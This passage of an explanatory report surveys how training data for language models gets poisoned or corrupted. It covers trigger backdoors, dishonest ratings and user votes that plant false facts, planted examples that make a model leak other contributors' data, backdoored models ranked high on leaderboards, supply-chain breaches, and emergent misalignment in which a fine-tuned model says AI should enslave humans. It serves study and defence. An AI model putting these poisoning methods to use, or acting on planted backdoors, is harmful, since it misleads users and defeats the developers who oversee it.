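So a harmful backdoor can survive a full course of clean training, but this one took far more than 250 documents. By the researchers' figures, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 short documents. They also tested the rare string with less poison in the largest model. With about 50,000 documents, the attack worked on 0.8% of prompts, and with 2,500 it worked on 1.4%, or about 14 prompts. The slightly better result with less poison is probably noise, since they trained only one model at each amount. The effect of the 2,500 documents was barely detectable, even though they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents did.

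These experiments cannot settle whether count or share matters, because every model trained on the same amount of text. Reducing the count always reduced the share equally. They do suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to the same poison, whereas in Graf and colleagues' tests of planted opinions, fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. (Hu and colleagues also cite the 250-document experiments as evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning, but Souly and colleagues reported that their own mostly did not.)

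### Medical misinformation

Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted AI-written medical misinformation in The Pile, a widely used public training dataset. In one experiment, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with roughly 2,000 articles containing false claims about vaccines. Harmful content in the trained model's output rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

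Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a news report reposted on a blog, gives different figures, with more than 7% of answers harmful at 0.001% poison and more than 10% at 0.01%. These are shares of all answers, while the other source gives an increase, so the two don't necessarily conflict. In Kowatek's figures, ten times as much poison produced much less than ten times as many harmful answers.

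Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, according to NYU Langone, the research team's institution. This is probably because the benchmarks cover medicine broadly, so a model can score well overall while giving false answers on one subject.

Alber and colleagues propose checking what a model writes instead. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. A program picks out the medical claims in an answer and looks for each one in the graph. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a check catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, so the two figures imply that about one in five warnings was a false alarm. The check works only for relationships that the graph covers, and it leaves the poison in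 the model.

The researchers also estimated that attacking Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, so the estimate assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. They did not test this assumption on a larger dataset.

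### General damage and the poison rate

Backdoor studies measure what happens when the trigger appears. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, instead measured how much the poison harmed a model's handling of ordinary text. Their poison resembled that of Souly and colleagues, with a trigger followed by gibberish or a switch to French, but they used more of it. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters at various poison rates and compared each with a clean model of the same design that had trained for the same time. Their measure of damage was

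Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

on clean text, so a Δ of 0.02 means that perplexity was 2% higher. They found that Δ was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poison rate and the exponent a was not a whole number. That was a surprise, because smooth theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2.

The prediction comes from picturing training as a search for the lowest point of a bowl. Each position in the bowl is a setting of the parameters, and the height is the model's error on clean text. A little poison pulls the model away from the lowest point, and doubling the poison doubles the distance. But the bottom of a bowl is almost level, so the first small step away from it raises the error very little, and the error grows with the square of the distance. With a single parameter x, training on poisoned data minimises approximately

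½hx² + εgx

where h is the curvature of the bowl and g is the strength of the poison's pull. The minimum is at x = −εg/h. The error on clean text at that point is ½hx² = ε²g²/(2h), which is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters, provided that the error is smooth and the bowl curves upward in every direction.

The exponent determines how much an organisation gains by removing half of the poison:

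| Exponent | Damage left after halving the poison rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 35% |
| 2 | 25% |

Halder and colleagues suggest that real models depart from the prediction because the bowl is nearly flat in many directions and training ends before the model reaches the bottom. The model settles quickly along steep directions but moves slowly along nearly flat ones, where it is still on the slope when training stops. A small push on a slope changes the height in proportion to the push, so part of the damage grows with ε instead of ε². The poison also pushes the model furthest in the nearly flat directions, because the clean data constrains it little there.

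Longer training has opposite effects on these two problems. The unfinished clean learning shrinks with training time T, as T^(−β), while the displacement from the poison grows as T^γ. Leaving out constants, the damage is

Δ ≈ εT^(γ−β) + ½ε²T^(2γ)

The two terms are about equal when T is near ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage there is proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)). If β is three times γ, the exponent is 1.5. If the unfinished learning disappears very quickly, β is large and the exponent approaches 2.

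This explanation is tentative, partly because it depends on Halder and colleagues' assumption that training stops near the point where the two terms balance. They found the expected abundance of nearly flat directions, but they looked for it in only one model, with 168 million parameters. The measured exponent also drifted during training and differed between model sizes, so developers have no single value they could use to predict damage.

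They also analysed a simpler statistical model that they could solve exactly. In it, each training example carries information about one feature, and a few rare examples have very large values. The learner caps the influence of any one example at a level τ. A low cap throws away useful information from rare clean examples, and a high cap lets poisoned ones do more damage. For one typical distribution of values, the damage is approximately

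K/τ² + Cετ² when each feature has few clean examples

(A/τ + Bετ)² when each feature has many

where K, C, A and B are constants. Choosing the best cap in each case leaves damage of 2√(KCε) and 4ABε. Halving the poison rate therefore leaves 71% of the damage in the first case and 50% in the second. When clean examples are scarce, one poisoned example can take over a feature, and a lower poison rate only means that fewer features are hit. When they are plentiful, they dilute the poison everywhere.

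### When the count matters and when the share matters

The same contrast probably explains why backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples. In the invented spam filter, 50 planted messages raised the score of the word "invoice" from 9% to 37.5%. With ten times as much ordinary mail, the word would appear in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, and the same 50 planted messages would raise its score only to 150/1,150, or 13%. But if the planted messages contain a phrase that never occurs in ordinary mail, they are the filter's only evidence about that phrase, however much other mail it trains on.

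When a trigger is rare, adding more clean text doesn't contradict what the poisoned examples teach about it, so the number of poisoned examples matters most. That number varies a great deal between attacks, from a few dozen examples in some fine-tuning runs to perhaps hundreds of thousands of documents for a harmful command that has to survive training on clean data.

The effect of poison on a model's general performance depends on its share of the training data, because all of the clean data counteracts it. Poison can therefore install a backdoor while doing almost no general damage. One of Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia models scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests.

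False claims fall somewhere in between. Their effect probably depends on their share of the text on that subject. A false claim about vaccines is diluted by a large literature that grows with the dataset, but there may be almost no other text about an obscure company. Graf and colleagues' planted opinions about well-known companies didn't clearly fit either rule. Before fine-tuning, the effect of the highest dose followed the share, but the lowest dose worked better on the larger models, which had been trained on more poisoned text.

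This difference determines how much partial cleaning helps. If general damage grows with the amount of poison raised to the power of 1.5, a filter that removes half of the poison prevents about 65% of the damage. The same filter might reduce 1,000 gibberish-backdoor documents to 500, but 500 were still enough to poison every model that Souly and colleagues trained with that number.

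## Poisoning through fine-tuning data, data contractors and shared models

Fine-tuning datasets often contain only a few thousand examples, so 50 planted ones can make up 1% of the data. Developers usually train on a fine-tuning dataset more than once. Fine-tuning also happens late in training, so less clean training follows to weaken the poison's effect. Much of the material comes from outsiders, including contractors, volunteers, users and the publishers of free datasets and models.

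### Instruction examples from contractors and volunteers

An instruction example pairs a request with an answer for the model to imitate, so its writer chooses the exact text that the model learns to produce. Some developers pay contractors to write these examples, including the questions and solutions in GSM8K, a widely used set of maths problems. Others use text from the public, as the makers of the chatbot Vicuna did when they fine-tuned it on conversations that people had shared online.

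An attacker can plant a narrow behaviour this way with few poisoned examples. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) cites an attack by Wan and colleagues that needed about 100 poisoned instruction examples to make a model respond badly whenever a chosen name came up. Some of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs used a similarly small number, a few dozen.

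Poisoned examples can also make a model reveal training data that other people contributed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from the public and then offers it as an online service. The attacker contributes a few examples, doesn't know which model the company started from, and later sees only the text that the service returns. The planted examples look like ordinary exercises, but some teach the model to produce a question about a topic when given the topic's name. The researchers expected that the model would then also produce questions that other people had contributed.

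They fine-tuned four open models on 5,040 ordinary examples plus 100 planted ones. Then they collected about 40,000 answers from each model on roughly 400 topics and counted how many of the other contributors' questions came back almost word for word. In the "direct" version, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer in each planted example. In the "hosted" version, the company collected conversations with its own chatbot, so the attacker wrote only the requests.

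| Model and dataset | No poison | Hosted | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.84% | 2.96% | 6.48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 2.31% | 2.50% | 2.77% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, maths | 1.85% | 2.75% | 4.47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths | 2.38% | 3.49% | 8.44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths and coding | 1.19% | 1.86% | 1.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths and coding | 1.90% | 2.14% | 6.07% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, maths and coding | 1.21% | 1.87% | 5.53% |
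| Qwen2.5-14B, maths and coding | 1.84% | 2.76% | 2.59% |

Direct poisoning more than tripled leakage in four of the eight combinations and barely changed it in two. Adding more planted examples didn't always increase leakage. With 50 of them, Qwen2.5-14B leaked 8.84% of the maths questions, slightly more than with 100 and 3.71 times as much as with none. Enlarging the ordinary part of the dataset made little difference to leakage, so here too the number of planted examples seems to matter more than their share of the dataset.

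Furukawa and Oprea present this as a threat to private data, but they used public maths and coding datasets as stand-ins, so their results don't show how often a model would reveal someone's name or medical history. In the main experiments, they trained the models to predict the requests as well as the answers. When they trained the models to predict only the answers, fewer requests leaked, although poisoning still increased the leakage in most combinations. The filters they tried missed most of the planted examples.

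### Dishonest ratings

Rating answers gives an attacker less control than writing them. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the second model that learns their preferences, called the reward model, gives every answer a score r. The gap between two scores represents the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high chances to the answers that people picked.

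A dishonest rater picks the worse answer, which pushes the scores the wrong way, but honest ratings of similar prompts push them back. Rando and Tramèr got around this with a trigger. Their attacker is a rater who writes harmful requests, adds the trigger at the end and prefers the more harmful answer. No honest rater uses the trigger, so nothing contradicts the lesson, and the reward model can learn two rules together:

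r(prompt, safe answer) > r(prompt, harmful answer)

r(prompt + trigger, harmful answer) > r(prompt + trigger, safe answer)

The researchers simulated this by altering a public dataset of about 42,500 ratings from the AI company Anthropic. Trained on the unaltered ratings, their reward model scored the safe answer higher about three-quarters of the time. On prompts with the trigger, that share fell to 44% when they poisoned 0.5% of the ratings, or 212, and to about 30% when they poisoned 4%. On prompts without the trigger, the reward model stayed about as accurate, even with 10% of the ratings poisoned.

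Getting the backdoor into the language model itself was much harder. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. This is probably because the attacker doesn't control the answers used in the last stage, when developers train the language model to earn high scores. The language model writes those answers itself, and if it rarely writes a harmful one, the corrupted reward model has few harmful answers to reward. The attacker needed less poisoned data when the models trained for longer or when the attack targeted a single harmful subject.

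This attack assumes that the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as in Anthropic's dataset. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could give the two jobs to different people. The attack also assumes that the developer reuses the rated prompts in the last stage.

Later work found that the share of ratings an attacker must poison depends on the training method and on which ratings the attacker can change. Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rated pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). According to *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), an attacker who poisons ratings at random needs to change about 4% to 5% of the data with either method. Under DPO, 0.5% was enough when the attacker picked the most influential examples. Picking examples this way did not work against training with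 a reward model, and Rando and Tramèr had likewise found that choosing the most harmful conversations hardly helped.

An attacker has to see and score a large part of the dataset to pick the most influential examples. A contractor who sees only their own batch probably can't do that, but someone who has broken into the contractor's systems might.

If an attack uses no trigger, its dishonest ratings have to outweigh the honest ones. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* found that making a model generally harmful could require poisoning as much as 25% of the data, even with well-chosen examples, and called that impractical. Degrading a reward model is easier. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the ratings. Reversing ratings at random did little, but reversing ones selected by their reward scores caused clear damage. One reward model's score on a test of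 ordinary chat fell from about 89 with 0.5% of the ratings reversed to about 58 with 5%.

Commercial bias falls in between, because a company's name can act as the trigger. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned pairs were enough to make a reward model favour answers that mentioned a chosen name. Swapping the name for a similar one noticeably weakened the preference, so the reward model had learned something about the name and not just the kind of text it appears in.

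### Votes from ordinary users

Some companies also train on their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can use these votes to plant a specific false statement, even though users can't write the model's answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. The random choice matters because a vote can't reinforce an answer that never appears, and has little effect on one the model already gives every time.

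The researchers first measured an upper limit on the damage such votes could do by putting the false answers directly into the training data, where they made up 200 of 2,000 examples. A model with 7 billion parameters then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open ones, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. An attacker who can only vote has less control over the data, but Hillel and colleagues report that votes alone also planted invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

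One example in ten is a very large share for a single user of a popular service. Hillel and colleagues respond by citing the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the share. This argument is more convincing for one of their test subjects, an imaginary animal that no other user would ask about, than for well-known facts.

### Models and datasets from public hubs

Few organisations train a language model from scratch. Most start from an already trained one, often downloaded from a public hub such as Hugging Face, and inherit whatever its publisher put in. The same goes for downloaded datasets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes fully vetting these resources as impractical for any single organisation.

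A publisher can train a model to leak whatever data a customer later fine-tunes it on. Furukawa and Oprea recreated an earlier attack of this kind to compare with their own. About 49% of the examples in the publisher's instruction training served the backdoor, far more than an outside contributor could plant. Even so, the rigged model leaked more than an ordinary one in only four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest increase was from 1.21% to 4.52% of the customer's questions. In the other four combinations, it leaked about the same or less. A customer's own training can therefore disrupt an inherited backdoor, but not reliably.

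People tend to pick models that rank highly on public leaderboards, and an attacker can also exploit this by getting a malicious model to rank highly. A high rank is therefore no evidence that a model is safe to use. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025), researchers trained models simultaneously on the leaderboard's benchmark data and on poisoned examples, so that the models climbed the rankings while hiding a harmful behaviour, such as inserting fraudulent links into summaries of product reviews. Some leaderboards have no fixed test and rank models by public votes on anonymous answers. For those, the researchers trained their model to leave inconspicuous marks in its text that would let the attacker recognise it.

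A poisoned model is different from a model file that contains malware. Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can hold program code along with the model's parameters, and the computer runs that code when it opens the file. The attacker can then take over the computer, even if nobody ever prompts the model. Software can scan for such code, and formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, cannot contain it. Neither precaution helps against a poisoned model, whose file may contain nothing except parameters. The backdoor is in the parameter values, where it is much harder to find than a malicious program.

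### Stolen keys and the breach at Mercor

Training data also passes through many ordinary programs, and the computers that run them often hold passwords and keys for the data stores. LiteLLM is a free library that connects applications to AI services from different companies. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes and searched the computers where they were installed for secrets such as database passwords and cloud access keys.

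Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used to check its code. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so its build system picked up a compromised one. Every build step ran in one shared environment that also held long-lived keys for publishing new releases, so the scanner could read those keys even though it didn't need them.

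Forty minutes was enough to cause widespread damage because many systems automatically install the newest version of a library. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026), a trade press article, reports that credentials from more than 2,500 organisations may have leaked.

The attack affected companies including Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor publicly confirmed the incident about a week after the malicious releases, as Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

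The intruder stole data from Mercor, but there is no public evidence that they altered any. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its experts in June, confirms that the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30, and that the intruder downloaded data, including personal information. (The letter calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy.) The notice doesn't mention altered data or discuss customers' training data, so it doesn't show whether the intruder could have changed the examples Mercor supplies.

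Claims about the rest of the stolen data are less well supported. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had taken hundreds of gigabytes from Mercor, according to Smalley, or as much as four terabytes, according to Nolan. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

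The breach at Mercor was a theft with no known data poisoning, but it shows how an outsider could reach a supplier of fine-tuning data without being hired as a contractor. If the stolen keys had given write access to the datasets, a week would have been plenty of time to change a few dozen examples. Stolen training data could also help the thief choose which ratings to poison in a later attack.

Similar attacks continued through the year. In May, someone published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official Python library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was unaffected by the attack because it didn't use Mistral's library.

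*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces an October attack on LiteLLM to a mistake in May, when the project accidentally published a file containing a master key for an internal tool. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site that stores its code. The token gave the attacker control of all the project's code, and they used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

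The attacker then tried and failed to change the release process through the normal approval system, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Publishing a release normally also required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could now publish a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with the other's. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let them remove the original rule anyway.

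The malicious version went out on October 21 and stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. When Martin wrote, five days after the release, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run, which suggests they wanted computing at the victims' expense. But a stolen cloud account may also include permission to change the training files stored in it. The owner would have to check those files for changes separately, because cancelling the stolen keys doesn't undo them.

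## How mistakes corrupt training data without an attacker

An owner who finds a wrong entry in a training file still has to work out whether an attacker put it there. A crawler can collect an illegal photograph by accident in the same way that it collects a comment planted by an attacker, and a contractor who misreads the instructions can reverse a rating just as a dishonest one would. Nobody chooses accidental errors for their effect, so the harm they do depends largely on whether they happen to form a pattern.

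### Wrong labels

Suppose that the staff who label mail for the invented spam filter get 5% of the messages wrong, in both directions and without any pattern. If a word would have scored s with perfect labels, its score becomes

s′ = 0.95s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.9s

The score of "invoice" rises from 9% to about 13%. Every other score shifts by the same rule, so the words keep their order from least to most suspicious. The filter still works if the company adjusts the score at which the filter blocks a message.

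That takes about 500 wrong labels. Now suppose the staff's only mistake is to take one supplier's mail for a scam, so they mark 50 legitimate messages containing "invoice" as spam. The score becomes 60/110, or 55%. A tenth as many errors do far more damage because they all push the same word in the same direction. Collecting more mail doesn't help while the staff keep making the same mistake. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and agencies in three other countries, also distinguishes random error, which balances out on average, from bias, which doesn't. In *SAFER*, too, reversing ratings at random had little effect, but reversing selected ratings had a large one.

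Errors in real datasets are mostly systematic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten well-known test sets, which researchers use to score finished models. They used a program to flag examples where a trained model confidently disagreed with the label. Five people then reviewed each flagged example (only a sample in the two largest sets), and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three reviewers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong.

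| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 categories | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 categories | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average over all ten was 3.3%, which is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that the program didn't flag. The mistakes followed patterns. People confuse a tiger with a cheetah, for example, but not with something unrelated.

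On the mislabelled pictures in the test data, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. They had apparently learned the labellers' habits from the training data. Correcting the errors did not change the models' overall rankings. But on ImageNet with corrected labels, a small model called ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled pictures rose by 6%. A company with messier data than ImageNet could therefore pick the worse model by trusting its own test scores.

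Wrong labels also spread when people build new datasets from old ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave 114 models about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Stronger models normally get a question right more often than weaker ones, so if they get it wrong more often, the answer key is probably at fault. Of the 200 questions that showed this reversal most clearly, 95% had wrong labels. One key preferred an answer claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Some of the errors came from older datasets, including GSM8K, and had passed into newer ones unchanged. (Another AI model, combining the opinions of several strong ones, decided which labels were wrong, so a mistake that strong models share could inflate the 95%.)

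One reward model agreed with the benchmarks' wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers had trained it on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which overlap with the sources of the benchmarks. The model may have learned the errors from this training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which from the model's answers.

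### Abuse images in LAION-5B

A web crawl can also collect material that is illegal to possess. In September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), another researcher warned David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that the public dataset LAION-5B might contain images of child sexual abuse. LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion image addresses with captions, which the non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had trained it on parts of the list.

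*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared training images with databases of known abuse material. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone resizes a picture, so Thiel also used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. Other programs searched for images resembling the matches. The researchers did not view the images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The researchers found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

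LAION had filtered the list for such material before publishing it. 404 Media found public chats from as early as 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of missing some. In December 2023, LAION withdrew LAION-5B and its other datasets, including LAION-400M.

The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links by comparing hashes of the original images with lists from child protection organisations, so its staff never had to open a link. It had computed the image hashes in 2023 as a defence against deliberate poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could swap images at expired domains.

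The Stanford team and LAION disagree about how much CSAM the dataset linked to. The Stanford team examined about 32 million entries and called its count "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and suspects that many of those links are dead. But that limit covers only images that child protection organisations already knew about, because hash lists cannot find new ones.

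Nobody has measured how much these images changed the models. The images made up only 0.000017% of the dataset, but there were about 1,000 of them. Carlini and colleagues planted about as many for each target word, although theirs were all copies of one picture. The Stanford report suggests that the images probably had some influence, but that a model can also produce abuse images by combining what it has learned separately about children and about sex.

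Withdrawing the list did not remove the copies already downloaded or the models trained on it. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face until August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thiel praised the new dataset but called on developers to withdraw the "tainted models" too.

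NudeNet, a smaller dataset, had the same problem for longer. It contains more than 700,000 images, and researchers use it to train programs that detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the images, or about 0.1%, are known or suspected to show abuse or similar harm to minors. NudeNet had been available since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

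Some companies now scan for this material before training. Amazon did so in 2025 and removed what it found, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). It sent 1.1 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects them, but NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says that none contained information anyone could act on. The number of reports also does not show how much abuse material was in the data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon set its matching so loosely that many reports were false alarms, and that it included neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC received just over 12,000 other reports of abuse material in AI training data in 2025.

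### Model-written text

Crawlers also collect text that language models have written, and a model trained on it learns from a sample of what another model produces. If a phrase has probability q of appearing in a sentence, the chance that it is missing from a sample of M sentences is

(1 − q)ᴹ

When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare content disappears first and the output becomes more uniform with each generation, which is called model collapse. A phrase that appears on average once in every 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000 sentences, while a phrase ten times as common has about a 0.004% chance. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the missing phrase or pass it on. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated that the time until a word disappears is roughly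 proportional to how often it appeared in the original text.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated model collapse with a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, repeating this for several generations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles worsened from about 20 to 28. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

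In the harsher version of that experiment, the original data disappears after the first generation. Developers rarely discard old data this way. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. The researchers trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories of the same size. The error on real test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones.

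Models still got worse when the researchers trained them on equally large sets of purely model-written stories, so a larger training set was not the whole explanation. In a simple statistical model, each generation adds as much error as the first if its output replaces the earlier data. But if the data accumulates, generation i adds only 1/i² as much, because each new generation's output is a smaller share of the whole. The sum for accumulated data, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65. The table gives the total as a multiple of the first generation's error.

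| What each generation trains on | After 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output, always the same amount | 10 | 100 |
| The latest model's output, in growing amounts | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The experiments have limits beyond the small size of the models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" stories, so these had less variety to lose than human writing. In a test with images of faces, the error kept rising even when the data accumulated, though much more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

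More recent work has not overturned the finding that keeping real data helps, but it is less reassuring about how much is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely model-written data and that accumulating real data reduces it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a small, fixed share of human data is not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% model-written data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because they defined collapse as error that keeps rising, and a model can stop improving without its error rising.

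The harder practical problem is telling synthetic text from human-written text. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume that the developer controls the whole cycle, knows which model wrote the text, or has reliable labels. Those conditions hold when developers generate and check their own synthetic examples, but not when they download a new crawl and may unintentionally train on the output of many other companies' models.

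### Insecure code and lists of numbers

Bad examples can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. In ordinary conversation, the resulting model sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. Answers like these made up about 20% of its responses to eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% on a broader set they had fixed in advance. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the requests explained that the code was for a security class, so the context seems to matter as well as the code.

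A company could plausibly cause this by accident, for instance by fine-tuning a coding assistant on old, unreviewed code. But every training answer in the main experiment was insecure, and most ordinary code isn't, so the result doesn't show what a few flaws would do. The effect was also weaker in most of the open models the researchers tried, and even the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered most questions normally.

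In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass between models through data that doesn't mention it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed any answer that contained more than numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, the lists came from a model that had learned to misbehave after being trained on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the lists still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of the test questions.

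The proposed explanation is that two copies of a model have almost the same parameters, so an adjustment that makes one copy write numbers more like the other's also tends to make the rest of its behaviour more similar. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points, which limits the danger from random machine-written text on the web. It matters more to developers who use one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same starting point, because they wouldn't find the problem by reading the data. However, the experiments used simple traits and large amounts of very uniform data, and nobody knows which traits would spread this way in normal development.

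### Correct data that goes out of date

Training data that was correct when a developer used it can also become unsuitable later, if the running model's inputs change and no longer match it. This is called data drift. The NSA guidance gives three examples: an antivirus program encounters a new type of malware, a merger changes who normally opens which files, and a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres. In the last case, a model that recommends servicing vans after 10,000 miles would start recommending it after 10,000 kilometres, or about 6,200 miles.

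Drift isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, but the two can have similar symptoms. Retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, also gives an attacker a new chance to insert poisoned data, as with the industrial detectors that Vassilev and colleagues discuss.

### Accident or attack

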